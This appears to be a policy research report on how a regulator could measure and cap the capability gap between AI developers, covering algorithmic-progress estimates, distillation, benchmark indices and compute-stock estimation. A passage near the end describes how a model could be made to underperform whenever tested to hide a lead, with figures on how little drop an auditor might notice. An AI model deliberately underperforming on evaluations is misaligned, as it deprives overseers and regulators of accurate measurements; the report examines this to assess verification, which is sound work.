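The most widely cited estimate for language models is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, got it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's size, its data and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β.

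N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger than they really are, by factors that grow exponentially. After t years, N acts like N × e^(at) and D like D × e^(bt). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by e^((a+b)t) even if nobody trains a larger model, and it doubles every

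ln 2 / (a + b) years.

The best fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold growth a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. With updated data, Epoch AI later widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold growth a year.

This model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, so it can estimate how fast the field improves on average but not how far one developer is ahead of another. The assumption could also distort the average. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the paper, argued that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower, and one of its authors has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

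Newer studies that include some post-training find faster progress. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold a year, ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Two other methods in the paper give tenfold and twentyfold.

The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls once somebody has reached that level. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), MIRI researcher Aaron Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into 12 levels by their score on a public index. At each level, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute to get a yearly rate. The median rate was 16-fold. A weighted average, using weights he chose, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

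The rates at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold figure rests on six models released within seven months, and leaving out that level would reduce the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. A commenter objected that the results depended on two models widely thought to be inefficient, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. He expected a twentyfold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

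Estimates of how fast methods improve can be absurd when they compare models released close together. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with a fifth of the compute. If that were a normal month's progress, methods would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

People who have looked at the same evidence disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and two estimates of around threefold. Epoch AI's article puts the figure at tenfold for all training combined, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but adds that the answer might be different on another day.

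### What a year's lead is worth

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but one has methods a year ahead of the other's. The table shows the resulting gap in effective compute, and how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level if its training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Leader's effective compute, FLOP | Time to match it with more compute alone | Time if the follower's methods improve too |
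|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10^26 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6× | 6 × 10^26 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 16× | 1.6 × 10^27 | 21 months | 8 months |
| 60× | 6 × 10^27 | 31 months | 9 months |

If the limit were three times the effective compute, the developers would be at the limit or up to 20 times over it, depending on which estimate the regulator believed.

The last column varies much less. If m is the yearly gain from better methods, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 5m a year, and it has to close a gap of m. This takes ln(m) / ln(5m) years. A higher m widens the gap but also lets the follower close it faster, so the result ranges only from five to nine months. A limit in months would therefore depend less on the uncertain value of m than a limit expressed as a ratio. It would still depend on whether the follower's methods improve as fast as everyone else's.

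The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this example. It measures how much less compute a developer needs to repeat what another has already done, and a developer that is catching up can learn from the leader's published work and even train on the output of the leader's model. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, which is harder to measure because it depends on what an older method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it.

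### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A single yearly rate also assumes that large and small developers benefit equally from a new method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions they removed one at a time had each cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes tested at once saved only a factor of 7.9, because many of the improvements overlapped.

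They then compared two designs, the Transformer and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at several sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of almost all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the part that no model can remove), and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5.

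Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and multiplied three gains:

1. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers saved a factor of 352.
2. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data saved a factor of 3.7. (An influential 2020 study had led developers to make models too large for their data, and a 2022 study corrected it.)
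3. Everything else they included saved a factor of 2.6.

The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. For a model of only 10^16 FLOP, the product might be 20, or about 1.3-fold a year. By these figures, a small developer that adopted every invention would have gained far less than a large one.

This makes effective compute depend on the reference method. Suppose two developers both use Transformers, and one reaches a loss of 3.4 and the other 2.5. Measured in Transformer operations, the second might have used ten times as much compute. Measured in LSTM operations, the gap would be 3.7 times as wide (29 divided by 7.9), or 37-fold. A law that set a limit in effective compute would have to name the reference method, and developers would have a strong interest in which one it named.

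The experiments are small, though. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope would change those figures a great deal, and better tuning of the LSTMs might have changed the slope. The comparison also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Better data

Much of the progress credited to better methods may come from better data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the changes in its design. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading term for gains that compute does not explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily,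 rewrite them, and add artificial examples aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining model designs and datasets from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection. The builders of UltraFineWeb trained a separate program to predict which text would improve a model. Changing the data helped more than changing the design. Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude from this that design work hardly mattered in those years.

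Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets in which the creators of one collection claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for it, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year can't help settle the question, because its equations don't separate cleaner data from better use of the same data.

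The difference matters for a parity rule because ideas can spread more easily than data. Researchers can take ideas with them when they change employers, but a company that has paid for a private dataset can keep it to itself, and its advantage may last longer than a year.

### Building on an existing model

A developer can also save compute by starting from a model somebody else has trained. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several ways to do this, including distillation. In "kickstarting", a trained system demonstrates a task to a new one, which may eventually surpass it. "Reincarnation" is a similar technique that reuses earlier systems in reinforcement learning.

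They estimate that these techniques can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. They therefore suggest lowering a legal threshold tenfold for any model trained with them, which would have reduced the American threshold of the time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. An alternative is to apply the rules to every model whose teacher was above the threshold.

The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed:

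- Kickstarted systems matched ones trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them.
- Microsoft's Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- In a direct comparison of language models with and without distillation, the best distilled models saved 60%, a factor of 2.5.

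Several of these systems are small or do only narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also base their argument partly on model size, but a model with a tenth of the parameters doesn't always need a tenth of the compute.

Another technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. It saves 20% to 76% of the compute, or a factor of 1.25 to about 4. It doesn't require access to another developer's model, so both the leader and the follower can use it.

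If a parity threshold applied a tenfold correction for distillation, a model that developer B distilled with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 4 × 10^26. B would then be level with a developer that actually used ten times as much compute, and the leader would be free to train something larger. The correction would be too large if distillation had saved B only a factor of 2.5.

### Reasoning and longer answers

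Some kinds of training add more capability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was probably based on GPT-4o, and the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI. The score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. The same compute used for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

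Two developers could each report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and get very different models if one used the last tenth for reasoning training and the other used it for more pre-training. This also helps explain GPT-5, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI concentrated on reasoning training instead of pre-training another model as large as GPT-4.5.

Some of o1's improvement came from using more compute for each answer, not from training. Normally the compute for an answer depends on the size of the model. Developers usually increase parameters and training tokens in proportion, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP then needs about 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates.

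Users can use much more compute per answer by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the normal compute may replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They would count this effect towards a legal threshold, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be treated as a 10^26 FLOP model if it used 1,000 times the normal compute to answer.

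A developer can't use up to 1,000 times as much compute on every answer for millions of customers, but it might be able to for a few difficult research problems. The gap between two developers can therefore be small on the problems they care about most and large in the products they sell, and its size depends on how much compute each has available after training.

### How developers with a tenth of the compute keep up

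Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese models have not fallen far behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether better methods could make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Better methods narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, since the gap stays tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

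Companies with little compute may invent better methods because they have to. DeepSeek has produced several well-known improvements, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some ideas work better in larger runs. The leading companies also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers, reasoning models, and the laws that relate compute to performance all came from Google or OpenAI.

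Copying is another way to catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can copy too, especially from competitors that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not saved them the cost of finding out what works.

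Training on the output of a leader's model favours the follower most, and it can take fairly little data. Developers have transferred the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 to other models with around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude.

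The results depend on the size of the student model. This table shows how well three models did after learning from R1, which has 37 billion active parameters.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
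| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student looks almost as good as its teacher on MATH, but it has learned very little of what GPQA Diamond tests, where guessing would give 25%. A comparison that used only MATH would greatly exaggerate the compute saved by distillation.

Epoch AI's article concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" but probably doesn't close it, though its author admits the evidence is patchy. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only 2.5 times behind in effective compute, which is within a threefold limit. The leader could return the gap to tenfold by keeping its best model private, with no change in either company's compute, although the follower would keep whatever it had already learned.

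The follower would still need to do its own reinforcement learning, since models learn to reason in many situations largely by trial and error. And if AI systems speed up research a lot, the company that can run the most copies of the best model will gain the most. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### Could anyone compare two developers fairly?

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training between organisations. While the TOP500 measures speed on a fixed task, MLPerf measures how long each participant takes to train the same model on the same dataset to the same level of quality.

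In the closed division, participants all train the same model in essentially the same way and may adjust only a limited set of training settings, so differences in training time reflect the hardware and the software that runs it. The open division allows other models and methods, which makes its results harder to compare.

Time alone could mislead, because a participant might find settings that make the model learn from unusually few examples. The organisers therefore publish reference convergence points, which record how many examples the standard version of the model needs at different settings. If an entry in the closed division needs significantly fewer examples, the organisers don't accept its time as it stands. Training also starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so the same system can need a different number of steps each time. To reduce the effect of this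 variation, participants repeat each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest.

How large is the effect of chance on a language model? Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, using data from the 2022 study that corrected the balance between parameters and data. They conclude that a developer needs to reduce the loss by about 2% to be confident of a real improvement. Loss falls roughly with compute to the power of 0.15, so the extra compute this takes is

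0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4%. This allows for chance in only one of the runs. If both vary independently by 1%, the difference has to be about 2.8%, which corresponds to 21% more compute. The 1% comes from published results for many different models, not from repeating one run with different random numbers, so it is only a rough guide.

By the same formula, tripling compute reduces the loss by 15%. Chance is therefore a much smaller problem for a threefold limit than the uncertainty about methods. But this applies only when the developers use the same data. Loss measures how well a model predicts a particular collection of text, so a regulator can't compare the losses two companies report for their own private datasets.

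An MLPerf for frontier models would cost too much and take too long to run. MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP implies about $500 million for a run the size of Grok 4's, if cost rises in proportion. Five repetitions would cost $2.5 billion, and if each took three months, the test would last 15 months. By then both developers would have newer models. Even MLPerf's largest language model test starts from a partly trained model and covers only a short stretch of training. A closed division would also make developers use the same model and data, when the regulator wants to know how much better their own are.

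A regulator could instead ask each developer to train a series of small models with its own methods, evaluate them on a common test, and extrapolate the results to full size. This would be affordable, but as Gundlach and colleagues describe, a method that saves little compute in a small run may save a great deal in a large one. Two developers could therefore perform equally in the test and differ widely at 10^26 FLOP.

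## Can rankings of models show the gap instead?

A regulator who cannot compare two developers' methods can still compare how their models perform. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, according to Epoch AI's data from May 2026. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, so Moonshot had more time to improve or copy methods. A regulator using a limit on performance would have treated the two models as level, even though Kimi K2.5 would have been far behind under a limit in FLOP.

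The main argument for measuring output is that a score reflects methods and data as well as compute, so nobody has to agree on a reference method or a correction for distillation. Outsiders can also test a released model without seeing its developer's records. But a developer has more ways to influence a score than to influence a count of operations, and the scores are too imprecise to separate many of the ranked models.

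### Putting many tests on one scale

Developers don't all run the same tests, and most tests become too easy after a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this with item response theory, a method from education that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The index gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score. Epoch AI compares the result to chess ratings.

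According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^α.

Two tests of the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which sets visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

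A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if a third model shares a test with each. The calculation uses only test scores, not release dates, compute or developers' names.

The scores also contain noise, which the calculation estimates separately for each test. With noise of 10 percentage points, a single result near 50% on WeirdML determines a model's capability only to within about 5 points, and one on ARC-AGI to within about 2. Epoch AI therefore scores a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%. It publishes the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval.

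Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and measures every other model against these two. It warns that a model's score may shift slightly as new results come in, even if its own results stay the same. These shifts can push the gap between two models past a parity threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Meta's Muse Spark by 4.2 points in the May 2026 data and by 9.2 points in the data from 1 September, so the gap would have exceeded a 5-point limit without either company releasing anything.

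A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can reach 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. Two developers whose models score the same on the general index could therefore be months apart in the field a regulator cares about.

### From points to months

At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, a 2-point gap is a lag of about 1.7 months, and at 15 points a year it is about 1.6 months. The choice of period affects the estimate much more. Epoch AI measured the usual rate from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and found that models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 2-point gap would be a lag of four months.

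Index points also correspond roughly to the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. METR, a research organisation, measures that length by the time a skilled person would need. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of task length. If this still holds, a developer 8 points ahead can automate tasks about three times as long.

The table shows each developer's highest-scoring model in the data from 1 September 2026. The fifth column converts the gap in points to time, at 14 points a year, and the last column gives the number of months since any model first beat that score.

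| Developer | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Lag from points, months | Lag by the calendar, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
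| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 10.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

OpenAI was only three weeks behind when the gap was measured by points, but almost three months behind when it was counted from 9 June, the release date of Claude Fable 5, which no OpenAI model had beaten since.

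The American developers have moved closer together. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta fell from 22 points at the end of 2025 to 7 in September 2026. Anthropic went from five points behind OpenAI to slightly ahead.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the date of these data. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 on both of the company's main indices. That result is also out of date, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

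### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the samples.

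This rule is generous. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag becomes six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), and at 14 points a year that is about seven months. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how it is measured.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months in data from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, yet Epoch AI found that open models lagged by only three months over almost the same period. American open models explain part of the difference, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than any Chinese model when it came out in July 2024. The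 matching rule may explain more of it, because Epoch AI counted two models as equal in the comparison between countries if they were within a point of each other.

Two government institutes run their own tests. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, using tests in five fields and a statistical model similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's index gives a similar lag for this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, a level GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's average lag for open models is about half as long because other open models did better and because its rule for measuring the lag is generous.

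Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, gives the best comparison because many people have tested it. CAISI (2026) called it probably the most capable open model at its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in cybersecurity for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated its lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

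| Evaluator | What the tests cover | Closed model at a similar level | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Several fields together | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
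| Epoch AI | General index | Gemini 3 Pro (1 point higher) | 7 |

The length of the tasks explains some of the spread. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so a test that stopped at step 11 would have shown a lag of four months instead of seven. AISI considers its simulations weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. The short tasks aren't very precise either. With 70 of them, the standard error of a success rate can be about 6 percentage points, so models with "similar" scores may have true success rates that differ by several points.

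How developers prepare for tests can also affect the measured lag. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. If so, an index built from public tests would understate the lag. AISI's results could overstate it, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

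Even with one set of scores, the lag depends on how you define it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes counting from the closest frontier model above the follower, from the closest one below it, or from a smooth line drawn through the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, these methods put GLM-5.2's lag at 6.9, 8.3 and 8.6 months respectively. The smooth line gives the longest lag here because the leading models of late 2025 were slightly below the trend. scaling01 prefers smooth lines because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have exactly the same score.

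None of these figures measures how far ahead the best closed model is today. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The cybersecurity lag may have changed since. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026.

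### How certain is a rank?

Suppose that two models take a test of 500 questions, and one gets 80% right and the other 78%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The lead is smaller than that, so it could easily be luck. For a 2-point lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual mark of statistical significance, the test would need about 3,200 questions. Even then, a model that really was 2 points better would reach the mark only about half the time. To reach it four times out of five would take about 6,500 questions.

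The evaluator needs fewer questions when comparing the models question by question. Both models usually get the easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong, and only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Models with these scores would differ on 33% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they differ on only 10%, about 960 questions are enough.

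A ranking multiplies the problem because each entry competes with all the others. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that rankings of schools and hospitals should show how uncertain each rank is. *Inference for Ranks* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for this. A simple version works as follows:

1. Compare one entry with each of the others, and count how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.
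2. Its highest possible rank is one more than the number that are clearly better.
3. Its lowest possible rank is the total number of entries minus the number that are clearly worse.
4. Use a stricter mark for "clearly" when there are more comparisons, because one of them is more likely to look significant by chance.

Google DeepMind is fourth of nine in the table of developers. If we treat the errors as independent, it is 2.3 standard errors behind Anthropic, 2.0 behind OpenAI, 2.9 ahead of Z.ai, and within about 1.1 of the other five. At the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, its rank is between third and eighth. Adjusting for eight comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.7. Only Z.ai is then clearly different, so Google DeepMind could be anywhere from first to eighth.

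The real range is probably narrower. All nine scores are above GPT-5's 150, so an error in that part of the scale would move them together and barely change the gaps between them. Epoch AI therefore compares two models within the same random sample instead of checking whether their intervals overlap. A regulator would also need those samples, not just the published intervals.

### Votes and private tests

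Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models using votes from users, who ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking. In a set of about 57,000 votes, removing two put a different model in first place. On another leaderboard, which used expert judges, they had to remove around 3% of the votes to change the top model.

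Those two votes were chosen for their effect, so losing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. The result also depends on the top two models being practically tied. A limit on the gap between developers would be much less sensitive to a few votes than a limit on their ranks, because two votes can swap nearly tied models but can hardly change the gap between them.

Private testing could have a larger effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and a developer reports only the best result, that result will on average be about two standard errors too high.

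The leaderboard's operators replied that they publish scores only for models released to the public, and that this stops developers from reporting only their best test score. New votes after the release would remove most of the luck from a model's score. But a developer that has tested 27 versions still knows which one voters like best, and voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

### One model, two scores

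On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and works out how to solve them. The model scored 62.7% with the software the foundation uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing how much of its earlier work the model can see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score and says the model has reached the test's upper limit.

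The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare developers, but 99.9% may be a better guide to what OpenAI can do, because the company can use the same features in its own work. A parity rule would have to specify the software as well as the test. If each developer could choose its own software, a follower could close part of the gap without training a new model.

Two models with the same score can also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 for about 40% of the cost on its general index and 60% on its programming index. On cybersecurity tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run DeepSeek about 45 times. A comparison at equal cost could therefore shrink DeepSeek's lag, or even reverse it on tasks where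 repeated attempts help.

High scores also make gaps harder to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. By Epoch AI's formula, a model rated 162 should get 97% on ARC-AGI and one rated 167 should get 99%. More than four months of progress would change the score by only 2 percentage points, which ordinary noise could hide.

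The index also can't score a model that gets above 90% on nearly every test, because a model needs four results between 10% and 90% to have a score. If one developer got far enough ahead, which is when a parity rule would need the score most, its best model could be missing from the index until somebody wrote harder tests.

### Models that score low, or have no score

Epoch AI's safeguards, like the TOP500's checks, are better at catching flattering results than the low ones a leading developer might want under a parity threshold. Epoch AI takes some results from developers' own reports, which may be selective, and balances them with its own tests and those of independent groups. These additional tests would help less if the model performed below its ability whenever anyone tested it.

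A developer might be able to hide a lead with little effort. To look 5 points weaker, a model that should score 80% would have to fall to 58% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, which an auditor might notice, but only to 73% on a test with WeirdML's slope. The developer could also offer testers a setting that makes the model reason less before answering. Epoch AI's data include results for GPT-5.5 at settings from "low" to "xhigh", so a rule would have to specify which one counts.

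Rankings can also miss models that companies keep private. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, competitive or commercial reasons, and that its estimates may therefore understate the gap. It lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, as unreleased and gives it no score.

The index can also make a developer look further behind than it is. In late April 2026, Anthropic's best model on the index was Claude Opus 4.7, which was 5.8 points, or about five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which has no score in the September data. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity it has seen. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index when Anthropic released it on 9 June, so a regulator who relied on the index would have seen Anthropic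 go from several months behind OpenAI to ahead of it in a day.

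## Could outsiders tell whether a limit had been broken?

A developer can keep its best model private, but the data centres used to train it are much harder to hide. Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute stock from its electricity use, its spending and chip makers' sales. For the five largest American developers, these estimates are probably within a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 of the truth. That is accurate enough to show that one developer has ten times as much compute as another, but often not to show whether a leader is above or below a threefold limit. Outside estimates of individual training runs are far less accurate, and none of these methods reliably counts hidden chips.

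### Estimating a developer's compute stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method that starts from whatever each company has disclosed. OpenAI is the easiest case because it published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. Correct the figure for rounding, for mistakes, and for a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other needs of the buildings. This gives about 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.
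2. Work out the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's, so the model assumes that it added each type in the proportion in which Nvidia sold it, after a delay for installation.
3. Convert power to chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A megawatt of newer GB200 chips has the same rated speed as about 1,210 H100s.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The middle result, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, is the estimate, and the range that holds the middle 90% of the results is its interval.

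A second method divides OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending by the price of renting a chip, which gives 1.64 million chips. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 chips estimated from spending and 384,000 from power.

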